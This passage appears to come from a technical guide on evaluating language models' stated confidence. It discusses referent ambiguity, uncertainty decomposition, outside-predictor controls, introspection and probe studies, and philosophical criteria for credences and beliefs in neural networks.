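Whether the 18-point difference is a fault depends on what the 90% is meant to measure. It is accurate as the chance that the answer is right about the person the chatbot picked. But a user who meant the guitarist needs to know the chance that the answer is right about him. If the chatbot could have predicted that it would misread a fifth of these questions, it should have stated 72%. The tester should therefore report how often the chatbot picked the intended referent, and how accurate and confident it was when it did.

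A mismatch can also make a system look underconfident. If a chatbot knows both birth years but thinks the question is equally likely to be about either John Williams, it might answer 1932 with 50% confidence. If every question on the test is about the better-known person, all such answers would be right. Errors can also cancel out. A chatbot that stated 72% for all 100 questions would look perfectly calibrated, even if it had never considered the ambiguity and was underconfident about what it knew.

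The simplest remedy is to specify the referent in the question, as in "When was the classical guitarist John Williams born?" This measures calibration without ambiguity about the referent, but only for questions that users phrase this clearly. To test ambiguous questions as users ask them, the tester can record the answer and confidence first, then ask which person the system meant. The system might name whichever person fits the answer it has already given, so its reply is evidence of the original reading but not proof.

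The tester should list the acceptable readings and their answers before seeing any replies. Otherwise almost any wrong birth year could be excused by finding another John Williams who was born that year. The tester also has to check which reading the system used in answers marked right. On yes-or-no questions, about half of the answers based on a misreading might be marked right by luck, so correcting only the answers marked wrong would make the system look too accurate.

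### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

Ambiguity causes a similar problem when the tester repeats a question and measures agreement. Suppose a chatbot answers 1932 half the time, when it means the composer, and 1941 the other half, when it means a different referent. Its semantic entropy is 0.69 nats. It would get the same score if it always meant the composer but split its answers evenly between 1932 and 1930, although it is unsure of a fact only in this second case.

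*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) separates these cases by having a model write several clarifications of the question. The system then answers each clarified version repeatedly. If $X$ is the question, $C$ a clarification and $Y$ the answer, the total entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(Y \mid X) = \underbrace{I(Y; C \mid X)}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{C}\left[H(Y \mid X, C)\right]}_{\text{remaining uncertainty}}$$

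The entropy of the answers to all the clarified questions, pooled together, is the sum of two terms. The first is the mutual information between answers and clarifications, which measures how much the answer depends on how the question is read. The second is the average entropy of the answers once the question is clear.

The table applies this to three invented chatbots. The first and third consider both men equally likely, and the second considers only the composer.

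| Answers about the composer | Answers about the guitarist | Total | Ambiguity | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 every time | 1941 every time | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1932 half the time, 1930 half | Not considered | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1932 in 90%, 1930 in 10% | 1941 in 70%, 1942 in 30% | 1.16 | 0.69 | 0.47 |

The first chatbot should ask which man the user means, the second should look up the year, and the third needs to do both. The method needs only text, but it multiplies the number of queries. Getting ten answers to each of five clarifications takes 50 queries.

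Answers can still be a misleading measure of how ambiguous a question is. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) describes two ways this happens. First, different readings can have the same answer. "Is John Williams a musician?" is as ambiguous as the question about his birth year, but the answers will not show it. Second, answers can vary even when there is only one reading. Suppose two clarifications specify "the composer of *Star Wars*" and "the composer of *Jaws*", and the chatbot answers 1932 to one and 1930 to the other. The formula would assign all 0.69 nats to ambiguity, although both descriptions refer to the same man. The chatbot has instead failed a substitution test, like the one with Guetta and Jack Back.

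The paper's remedy is to group the clarifications by meaning before measuring ambiguity. The two descriptions of the composer would then count as one reading, and the disagreement between 1932 and 1930 would count as uncertainty about the year.

Grouping cannot recover a reading that the model never produces. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) treats ambiguity as dependent on the knowledge of the model that answers. A chatbot that has never encountered the guitarist will not suggest him as a referent, so its answers may show no ambiguity. A tester who wants to know whether the chatbot would mislead the guitarist's fans should take the list of possible referents from an outside source, such as an encyclopedia's page of people with the same name.

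## Comparing stated confidence with outside predictors and internal activations

Even when the tester and the chatbot mean the same John Williams, a good calibration score does not show why the chatbot is 90% confident in its answer. The 90% might reflect the chatbot's own recall of his birth year, or only the musician's fame, which an outsider could also judge. A tester with text-only access can investigate this by checking whether an outsider predicts the chatbot's mistakes as well as its stated confidence does. Researchers with access to the activations can also compare them with the stated confidence.

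### The outside-predictor control

The outside predictor can be another language model, or a classifier trained on past answers marked right or wrong. It receives the question and the chatbot's answer, with no access to the chatbot's internal states, and estimates the chance that the answer is right. The tester compares the predictor's AUROC with that of the chatbot's stated confidence. If the predictor does as well, the stated confidence need not involve any self-knowledge.

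A tie does not prove that self-knowledge is absent, because two predictors can reach the same score using different information. The tester can therefore also check whether the stated confidence $c$ adds anything to the outsider's estimate $o$, by fitting

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 o + \beta_2 c$$

to some marked answers and testing it on others. If including $c$ improves the predictions, the stated confidence contains information that this outsider lacks, though a better outsider might have it.

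In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model as an outside predictor of whether other models' responses are correct. They trained it on graded responses from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on 20 benchmarks. On 1,953 new responses, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.610 for the models' stated confidence and 0.649 for stated confidence combined with response length. (These figures are from the paper's main results; a summary box gives 0.88 against 0.65.) After recalibration, stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error than the predictor (0.009 against 0.107) but a worse Brier score (0.231 against 0.164), because it did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

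On 397 questions that some models got right and others got wrong, Pinocchio tended to rank the right responses higher, so its scores did not reflect question difficulty alone. Model names may have helped, since stronger models are right more often, but its AUROC was still 0.813 without the model and benchmark names. Hedging had little effect on its AUROC. Deleting words like "maybe" from the responses changed it by less than 0.002, and inserting them lowered it by about 0.02.

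The comparison is unequal, however. Pinocchio learned from marked answers, whereas the models had no matching training in stating their confidence. Hayes and colleagues also counted refusals and empty replies as wrong, and an outsider can easily spot those. Their result shows that outsiders can see much of what predicts an error, but it does not show how much the models could report about themselves with the same training.

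This hardly matters to a tester who only wants to find errors. Pinocchio also worked on 13 models not in its training data, with a mean AUROC of 0.814. Hayes and colleagues tested recalibration on four of these models. Pinocchio's probabilities were badly calibrated at first, with calibration errors between 0.21 and 0.30, but recalibrating with 100 marked answers per model reduced the error to about 0.06.

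In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B the same training to predict their own correctness and each other's on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. When both models had Llama's answers, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly. Xiao and colleagues then hid the answers and had both models predict whether Llama would get each question right. Llama's predictions were correct 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%.

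These two figures are weaker evidence against self-knowledge than they seem. Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so a predictor that always predicted success would do about as well as either model. Better evidence comes from a smaller model that Xiao and colleagues trained to predict whether Llama 3.1-8B would answer correctly. It reached an AUROC of 0.857 when trained only on Llama 3.1-8B's record and 0.890 when trained on the records of eight models, so different models' mistakes must have a lot in common.

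### A shared estimate of difficulty

If models make similar mistakes, a model's stated confidence could be useful without reflecting anything specific to that model. Moran and Whiting tested this in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), using 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Before a model tried a question, they asked it to say yes or no to whether it could answer correctly.

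Suppose two chatbots estimate difficulty in the same way, but one says yes more readily. They will disagree about some questions, but the bolder one will always be the one that says yes. Moran and Whiting looked for this pattern by assuming that model $i$ has a hidden score $Z_i$ for each question and says yes when

$$Z_i > \tau_i$$

where $\tau_i$ is the model's own threshold. They then estimated how strongly the hidden scores of different models were correlated. On general-knowledge questions, a single shared factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in the scores. The pattern was weaker on the law questions and on a harder knowledge test. In mathematics and programming the method's assumptions did not hold, so its results there are only exploratory.

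Sharing an estimate of difficulty would be reasonable if all models found the same questions hard. On the general-knowledge questions, one factor did account for about 68% of the variation in performance. The confidence factor correlated with the performance factor at 0.591 over all questions, but at only 0.230 when Moran and Whiting left out questions on which nearly all the models gave the same judgement or had the same result. The shared estimate was therefore least useful on questions where the models differed, which are the ones where a user most needs to know which model to trust.

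Moran and Whiting also compared the models in pairs. If Claude says it can answer a question and Gemini says it cannot, Claude should do better on that question more often than not. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 0 when differences in confidence are unrelated to differences in performance and 1 when they match perfectly. The average was 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics. This small correlation disappeared among models of similar overall accuracy.

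On a set of competition mathematics problems, the relationship did hold among models of similar accuracy. It came mainly from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason, because the reasoning models often solved the problem before stating whether they could. Moran and Whiting do not count this as self-knowledge, since they want to know whether a model can assess an ability without using it. But a user has no reason to exclude these cases, because trying a problem is a good way to find out whether one can solve it.

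In a further test, they asked one model per benchmark (two for general knowledge) to make the same yes-or-no judgement 20 times and used the share of yeses as the model's confidence. The table compares the AUROC of this confidence with that of two outside predictors. The first, the consensus, is the average judgement of all the models. The second, a text classifier, uses simple features of the question and of the model's reasoning about its confidence, such as how often words like "maybe" and "stuck" appear.

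| Benchmark | Model | Own judgement | Consensus | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| Harder knowledge test | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| Competition mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
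| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |

The consensus has an advantage unrelated to self-knowledge, because averaging many judgements cancels some of their errors. The comparison of pairs is better evidence because it involves no averaging, but it relies on a single yes or no from each model. Two models that would have said 60% and 95% could both answer yes, and the test would not detect the difference. The text classifier's results suggest that the reasoning sometimes contains signs of doubt that are missing from the final judgement, so a tester who can see the reasoning should keep it.

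### The debate over privileged access

Philosophers say people have privileged access to their own mental states when they can know them in a way that others can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can usually recognise in themselves without observing their own behaviour.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, proposed a test of privileged access for language models. They trained a model to predict features of its own replies, such as the second character or whether it would choose a short-term gain. They trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B's predictions of its own behaviour were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's predictions of Llama's behaviour. When they changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions changed to match. They suggest that the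 model might internally compute the reply it would give and then read off the feature.

Before the special training, models predicted their own replies about as well as always guessing the most common reply would. Even afterwards, they struggled with longer outputs such as stories. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song and colleagues, 2025) questions whether results that depend on such training show that models introspect without it. It also controls for how similar two models are, since a model can predict a similar model well without access to that model's internal states.

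Later that year, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song and colleagues, 2025) examined a self-report that looks like introspection, in which a model writes a sentence and then judges whether its temperature setting was high or low. The model could judge correctly just by noticing that the sentence is odd, as any reader could, because high temperatures tend to produce odd sentences. The model that wrote the sentence was no better at judging the temperature than other models given the same prompt and sentence. Song and colleagues argue that a self-report counts as introspection only if it is more accurate than the judgement of an outsider with the same information.

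Newer results are divided. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their replies, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's own explanation of an answer helped more in predicting its behaviour than an explanation from a different model, even a stronger one.

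One reason for the disagreement may be that models often succeed and fail on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model given the same question. On complete test sets, the other model's activations usually worked just as well. But the models they compared were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so activations that predicted one model's success also predicted the other's.

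Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On two sets of factual questions, probes on a model's own activations had AUROCs 0.015 to 0.034 higher than the best probes on another model's activations. On mathematics questions, they had no advantage. This makes sense if factual errors depend partly on what a particular model has memorised, such as the birth year of a little-known guitarist, while mathematical errors depend more on the problem.

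Models do seem to contain some information that outsiders lack, but not much, and they may not use it when they state their confidence. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even a report based on such information might not be introspection. Everything a model writes depends on its activations, including its judgement of whether a film review is positive, but nobody calls that judgement introspection. Their strict definition also requires the model to represent its own state as a state, which accurate reports alone cannot establish.

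### Whether confidence tracks truth or commitment

A model's stated confidence might reflect something particular to that model without being mainly an estimate of whether its answer is right. Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind tested this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (June 2026). A model answered a question, then rated its confidence in a separate step. It had not been told that a decision would follow. Later it was given its answer again and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to an imaginary user, or to abstain and say "I don't know".

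Kumaran tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, each without extended reasoning, on the same two sets of multiple-choice questions. The models rated their confidence on a scale of ten verbal labels and on a scale from 0 to 100. As a third measure, Kumaran took the token probability of the chosen option and calibrated it on separate questions.

The decision–truth gap compares how well a confidence measure predicts the two outcomes:

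$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The first term is the chance that a randomly chosen answer the model committed to has higher confidence than one it withheld. The second is the usual AUROC for right and wrong answers. A positive gap means the measure is better at predicting whether the model will commit to an answer than whether the answer is right.

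| Measure | AUROC for correctness | Decision–truth gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled ratings | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Ratings from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Calibrated token probabilities | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

Kumaran also tested four models that reason before answering, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, on four question sets. The gap for labelled ratings was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16. In the first four models, the gap remained under a more neutral prompt that left out the original's advice to be cautious.

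These results are compatible with the earlier finding that models often answer when their stated confidence is low enough that they should pass. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so a model's ratings can predict which answers it withholds even if it withholds far too few. However, Ghosh and colleagues found almost no such relationship for the numerical ratings of small models.

### The threshold explanation

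A positive gap can arise even when confidence is purely an estimate of truth. Suppose a chatbot's confidence is such an estimate and is perfectly calibrated. The chatbot states 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% equally often, and withholds every answer below 60%. Its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, so the AUROC for abstention is 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.76, because some answers at 90% are wrong and some at 30% are right. The gap is 0.24, close to the largest that Kumaran observed.

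To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of each rating that token probabilities could account for. If $c_i$ is the rating for answer $i$ and $t_i$ its calibrated token probability, the residual is

$$r_i = c_i - (\hat{a} + \hat{b}\,t_i)$$

where $\hat{a}$ and $\hat{b}$ give the best-fitting straight line. A positive residual means that the rating was higher than usual for an answer with that token probability. Kumaran reasoned that if ratings are only a noisy version of the same estimate of truth, the residuals should be random and predict neither outcome.

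The residuals of the labelled ratings still predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64. The median for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. When Kumaran reversed the procedure and removed from token probabilities what the ratings could account for, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). Stated confidence therefore contained information that token probabilities did not capture, which was related to whether the model later abstained but had little to do with whether its answer was correct.

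That extra component could still be a mistaken estimate of truth. A chatbot might overestimate how much it knows about film music, and so give its answers about film composers high ratings and commit to them. If its token probabilities do not contain the same mistake, the residuals will predict commitment but not correctness, as they did in the experiment. Kumaran accepts that an inaccurate estimate of correctness can still count as confidence, and claims only that the ratings are organised more around commitment than around truth. Either way, a user who treats the rating as a guide to accuracy will often be misled.

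### Evidence from activations and steering

Kumaran also trained two probes on Gemma 4's activations from just after it answered, before a prompt offered it the choice to abstain. One probe predicted whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94. The other predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probes used almost unrelated patterns of activation.

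Probes show only that activations contain information, not that the model uses it. Kumaran therefore also used activation steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs. The first step was to subtract Gemma 4's average activations on answers with low ratings from those on answers with high ratings. The difference is a direction $v$ associated with stated confidence. The same procedure for token probabilities gives a direction $u$. Removing from $v$ whatever it shares with $u$ leaves

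$$v_{\perp} = v - \frac{v \cdot u}{u \cdot u}\,u$$

Pushing the activations along $v_{\perp}$ towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Pushing them the other way had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already seldom abstained. The part of $u$ that was separate from $v$ also affected abstention.

This result is harder to reconcile with the threshold explanation, because a pattern linked to the ratings changed decisions even after Kumaran removed what it shared with token probabilities. But the result comes from one model and 200 test questions. In Gemma 3, the directions for ratings and token probabilities were too similar to separate. Steering also does not show what the pattern represents, and a mistaken estimate of truth could influence decisions in the same way.

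*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran et al., March 2026) had already used steering to show that confidence can influence abstention. Models answered 1,000 questions with no option to abstain, then saw the same questions with that option. Confidence from the first round predicted abstention in the second, and its effect was about ten times as large as those of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a search could find relevant information. In Gemma 3 27B, steering towards high confidence reduced abstention and steering towards low confidence increased it.

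The steering in the March study has a weakness that the June study avoids. To find high-confidence and low-confidence cases, the researchers subtracted the model's probability of abstaining from its probability for the best answer. The resulting direction therefore included the tendency to abstain, so its effect on how often the model abstained is unsurprising. In June, Kumaran took the directions from activations recorded before the model was told it could abstain.

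*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* supports the general conclusion without using self-reports. It tests whether models can use their confidence strategically, and finds increasingly strong signs of this in leading models released since early 2024.

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities for 30 open models on eight classification tasks. The two measures had a correlation of 0.48 when each was averaged over whole tasks. The average correlation was only 0.135 on individual questions, which are what matter to a user deciding whether to trust an answer. Much of the mismatch came from models that gave nearly every answer the same high confidence rating. Zhang and colleagues call token probabilities "internal confidence", but these are the model's outputs, not its activations. They can also be miscalibrated, so a low correlation does not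 show which measure is inaccurate.

### Probes need controls too

A probe may succeed by picking up surface features of the question, such as its topic or a famous name, so its output is not necessarily a truer measure of the model's confidence than what the model states. Ashuach and colleagues found that the names and nouns in factual questions, without the grammar, accounted for a substantial part of how well correctness could be predicted. In Ghosh and colleagues' comparison, the probe was not reliably better calibrated than stated confidence.

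Kumaran checked for this by training the same probes on activations from the end of the question, before the model had answered. The AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.68 for the later decision and from 0.66 to 0.53 for correctness, so features of the question alone cannot explain the original result. Features of the answer might explain some of it, because the later activations also reflect which option the model chose. A stricter control would be an outside classifier that receives the question and the chosen option but no activations.

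Singh and colleagues used such a control to re-examine a study in which models had to report whether they were relying on a learned fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, or on a contradictory text that named Rome. The correct label, one of three, came from the model's activations, so a correct report looked like self-knowledge. Llama 3 70B got 46% of one set of labels right, while a simple classifier that received only representations of the words "France" and "Rome" got 50% right.

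Singh and colleagues ran a second control on an experiment in which models had to report labels supplied by a probe. They shuffled the probe's training labels so that it measured an arbitrary pattern in the activations instead of a meaningful one. A model that could read its own activations should still be able to report this pattern, but the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

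Probes trained to predict correctness can also learn a different quantity that usually goes with it. Yax, Palminteri and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models, each with a probe attached, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The average correlation with true accuracy was 0.73 on new topics, compared with 0.04 for the confidence that the untrained models stated. But on science and medical questions the predictions followed the models' consistency more closely than their accuracy. If $H$ is the entropy of the model's answers and $M$ the number of options, consistency is

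$$1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

Suppose a model gives one wrong option a probability of 97% and the other three options 1% each. Its accuracy on the question is 1%, but its consistency is 0.88. A probe that has learned to measure consistency will give this answer a high score. Even with access to the activations, it therefore misses confident errors, just as repeating the question and measuring agreement does. On arithmetic, where the test questions were closer to the training questions, one model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy. A probe that works well on familiar questions may therefore fail on new ones without any obvious sign.

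It also matters when researchers read the activations. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight models rate states such as happiness and interest during conversations, and compared the ratings with probes for the same states. Where ratings and probes were clearly related, probe readings taken before the model was asked for a rating explained 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, while readings taken afterward explained 13.6%. Asking for a rating shifted the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did an unrelated question about the length of the last reply. The models were not rating their confidence, but researchers who read the activations only after asking a model how confident it is could face the same problem, because they may be measuring a state that the question helped to create.

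## What external tests can show about internal representations

Suppose a chatbot has passed every test so far. It reports 90% confidence that the composer John Williams was born in 1932, and its answers at that confidence are right nine times in ten. It gives lower numbers to its wrong answers, and it declines to answer when the penalty for a mistake makes that sensible. Saying that the chatbot really is 90% sure about Williams involves several claims, and the tests support some of them much better than others.

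### Four claims

| Claim | Example | What it needs besides the test results |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Answers about musicians at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. | Future questions, settings and model versions that resemble the tested ones |
| Information | Something in the system distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. | Very little, if its stated confidence already separates them |
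| Role | One internal state influences both the number it states and its choice to answer or pass. | Evidence that the same state causes both |
| Credence | That state is a degree of belief. | A theory of what makes a state a credence |

Each claim covers more of the system's internals than the one before, but a system can satisfy a later claim without satisfying an earlier one. For example, a chatbot that assigned 30% confidence to its right answers and 80% to its wrong ones would be unreliable, but it would clearly have information about which answers were right.

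A state can also help control what a system does without being a credence. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the example of a thermostat, which plausibly represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal. The state that represents the current temperature helps control the heating, but few people would say the thermostat believes the room is cold.

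### How much information the outputs reveal

A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, supports the step from test results to information. Let $Y$ be whether an answer is right, $S$ the system's internal state after answering, and $R$ the confidence it then reports. The report depends only on the internal state and on the random choice of tokens, so it cannot contain information about $Y$ that the state lacks:

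$$I(Y;R) \le I(Y;S)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the entropy of the other.

Forecasters A and B from the section on scoring show what this means in practice. Both got 60 of 100 answers right, so without any report the entropy of $Y$ is 0.673 nats. Forecaster A's constant 60% contains no information. Forecaster B's reports sorted the answers into two equal groups with accuracies of 80% and 40%, which reduces the entropy to 0.587 nats. B's internal states must therefore contain at least 0.086 nats per answer about correctness. (In small samples, chance differences between the groups make this estimate too high.)

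The inequality gives no upper limit on the information in a system's internal states. Forecaster A's internal states might separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, even though it learned in training to write "60%" every time. An uninformative report is therefore no evidence that the system lacks the information.

The inequality also doesn't show how the system stores the information. If B wrote "blue" instead of 90% and "green" instead of 30%, its reports would contain the same 0.086 nats. The system might store a probability, a measure of how familiar the topic is, or a pattern spread over thousands of activations.

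In the technical sense, any system that keeps a copy of a clear factual question and its answer has all the information about whether the answer is right, because the two together determine it. The number 8,633 similarly determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but most people could not name them at a glance. A useful confidence report shows that the system has the information, as the inequality requires, and has also turned some of it into a form that a reader can use.

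### When an action reveals more than a number

The same reasoning applies to actions. In the earlier example of 100 patients, a model gave everyone a 30% probability of illness but diagnosed illness more often in those who were ill. Because the probabilities were identical, they contain no information about which patients were ill, but the decisions contain 0.063 nats per patient. The state that produced the decisions must have contained at least that much. Yamin and colleagues found similar gaps between stated probabilities and decisions in real models. Freedman and Toni found that models' choices revealed more about what drove those choices than the reasons the models gave.

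The model gave the probability and the decision in separate conversations, and the inequality applies only to the one with the decision. The decision therefore does not show that the model had information its answer of "30%" did not reflect. The question about what to do may have led the model to use a symptom that it did not use when asked for a percentage.

Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which a system has even when they are inactive. In a neural network, the activations would encode occurrent attitudes and the weights would encode dispositional ones. The medical test shows that a model with these weights can separate some ill patients from healthy ones, but not that it was actively representing the difference when it stated the probability. A tester could ask the model to do both in one conversation, but it might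 then make its second reply match its first.

### Block's lookup table

A claim about an internal role is harder to establish, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an extreme case, an imaginary machine that looks up its replies in a list of conversations. Its programmers have listed every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator replies, the machine repeats the search with all three sentences, and so on.

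Block argues that a machine that looks up its replies in a table would have "the intelligence of a toaster", even if it replied sensibly to anything, because its programmers did all the thinking. A similar table could list a well-calibrated confidence for every question and a suitable decision for every set of payoffs. A system using this table would pass the tests in the earlier sections without having any state that estimates whether an answer is right.

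Block argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is challenging a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. It seems impossible to build because there are too many possible conversations. Block cites an estimate that there are about $10^{30}$ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, which gives $10^{1500}$ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

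That reply is a valid objection to the definition, but testers study real chatbots. Even a table with one confidence for each meaningful 20-word sentence would need $10^{15}$ entries, a thousand times the number of weights in a trillion-weight network. If a chatbot gives useful confidences for a wide range of new questions, it must produce them by a method much more compact than a list.

This inference uses facts about the machine's size as well as its behaviour. Block makes a related point about a proposal to count a system as intelligent only if it avoids a search that grows exponentially. The proposal excludes the table by adding a condition on internal processing, so anyone who adopts it accepts that behaviour alone is not enough.

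Size does not rule out small shortcuts, however. Block suggests that a limited set of stored conversations plus some tricks might do as well as ordinary people, who misread sentences and get bored. Stating more confidence about famous musicians than about obscure ones is a shortcut that would need even less storage.

Block also describes a player, Jones, who faces two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence of Jones's own ability. Similarly, if a chatbot copies how sure people sound, the confidence it expresses is not evidence of how sure it is.

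### Keeling and Street on measuring credences

Even if tests rule out shortcuts, researchers still need to show that a useful internal state is a credence. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a model usually mean this literally. They take a credence to be a real mental state that helps to cause behaviour. On a rival view, common in economics, credences just summarise consistent choices. But researchers who held that view would study a model's choices rather than ask it for percentages.

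Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences, or degrees of confidence, but they find the evidence inconclusive. A model that moves through a simulated environment using text commands and then describes the layout might have credences about where things are, or it might be relying on statistical patterns in language. Probes can predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, but the activations might, for example, encode desires that happen to correlate with the truth.

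Keeling and Street doubt that the usual methods measure models' credences, even if models have them. They object that a model generates its reported confidence by random sampling, so a model with a credence of 0.75 might write "75%" in one conversation and "90%" in another. Averaging many reports would help, but the tester would then be relying on the distribution of repeated answers, which has its own problems.

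That distribution depends on settings, such as temperature and top-p sampling, that have nothing to do with what the model believes. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds a chosen value $p$. In the earlier example with three first names, "David" had a probability of 66.5% at a temperature of 1. With $p$ set to 0.5, the program would choose "David" every time, and agreement would rise to 100%. Keeling and Street suggest setting both temperature and $p$ to 1, which reproduces the probabilities the model learned in training.

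This removes the distortion but does not explain why a model's credence should appear as the frequency of its answers. A person who is 70% sure that Williams was born in 1932, and who gives their best guess 100 times, will say 1932 every time. A model might give each answer in proportion to its credence in that answer, but this needs evidence.

Token probabilities avoid sampling, but they apply to tokens, whereas credences apply to propositions. Keeling and Street therefore look for a "bridge principle" to connect the two. Suppose a tester asks whether the composer was born in 1932, and the model gives these probabilities to the next token:

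| Possible next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 50% |
| "yes", "sure" and other ways of agreeing | 15% |
| "No" and its equivalents | 15% |
| "probably", "unsure" and similar | 17% |
| Irrelevant tokens, such as "triangle" | 3% |

The simple principle takes the probability of "Yes" as the credence that the composer was born in 1932, which gives 50%. It fails because it ignores "yes" and "sure", which express the same judgement. The additive principle includes them and gives 65%. But the same method gives 15% for "No", so the two credences add up to only 80%. They should add up to 100%, because the composer either was or was not born in 1932.

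The normalised principle divides by that total, which gives $0.65/0.80$, or about 81%. It leaves out the other tokens on the grounds that they express no attitude to the question, which is true of "triangle" but not of "probably" or "unsure". A better principle would have to include tokens that do express one, and it is unclear how to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" in a single credence. It would also have to deal with rewording, since a model may give different probabilities when the tester asks "Is it true that he was born in 1932?"

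These objections show that none of the principles exactly defines a credence, but they matter less for a rough measurement. If the tester asks for one word and the model assigns 99% of the probability to clear forms of yes and no, the additive and normalised principles differ by at most one percentage point. Rewording remains a problem, but a tester can measure how large it is.

### Criteria for a belief inside a network

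Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs in the network itself. A researcher can learn which of two events a person thinks is more likely by letting them choose which event will earn them a dollar if it happens. A language model cannot receive the dollar and may not want it, but researchers with full access can read and change every activation. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal representation a belief, and a representation can meet each one by degrees.

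| Criterion | What the representation must do | Related test using only text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Be mostly right where the model should know the truth | Mark the answers and score the confidence |
| Coherence | Respect logic and probability, and survive rewording | Look for contradictory probabilities |
| Uniformity | Have the same form across subjects | None, though calibration can be compared across subjects |
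| Use | Help to determine what the model writes | Check whether choices follow stated confidence |

A probe can be accurate without detecting truth, because other properties can coincide with truth in a set of test statements. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier re-examined probes by Azaria and Mitchell that distinguished true statements from false ones more than 80% of the time on common facts. The statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, which showed that the probes had not detected truth in general.

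Coherence alone is also too weak a test, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could be nearly as coherent as a representation of what is true. To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers can push its activations for a true statement towards the pattern for false ones. If the model then does worse at judging statements, it was probably relying on that pattern.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied the four criteria to language models. They trained probes on the activations passed between layers and on single attention heads, which move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering their activations reliably changed their behavior, which is evidence that they meet the use criterion. Coherence was moderate. When trained on diverse data, the probes found a consistent direction for truth across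 subjects. They conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by the role it plays.

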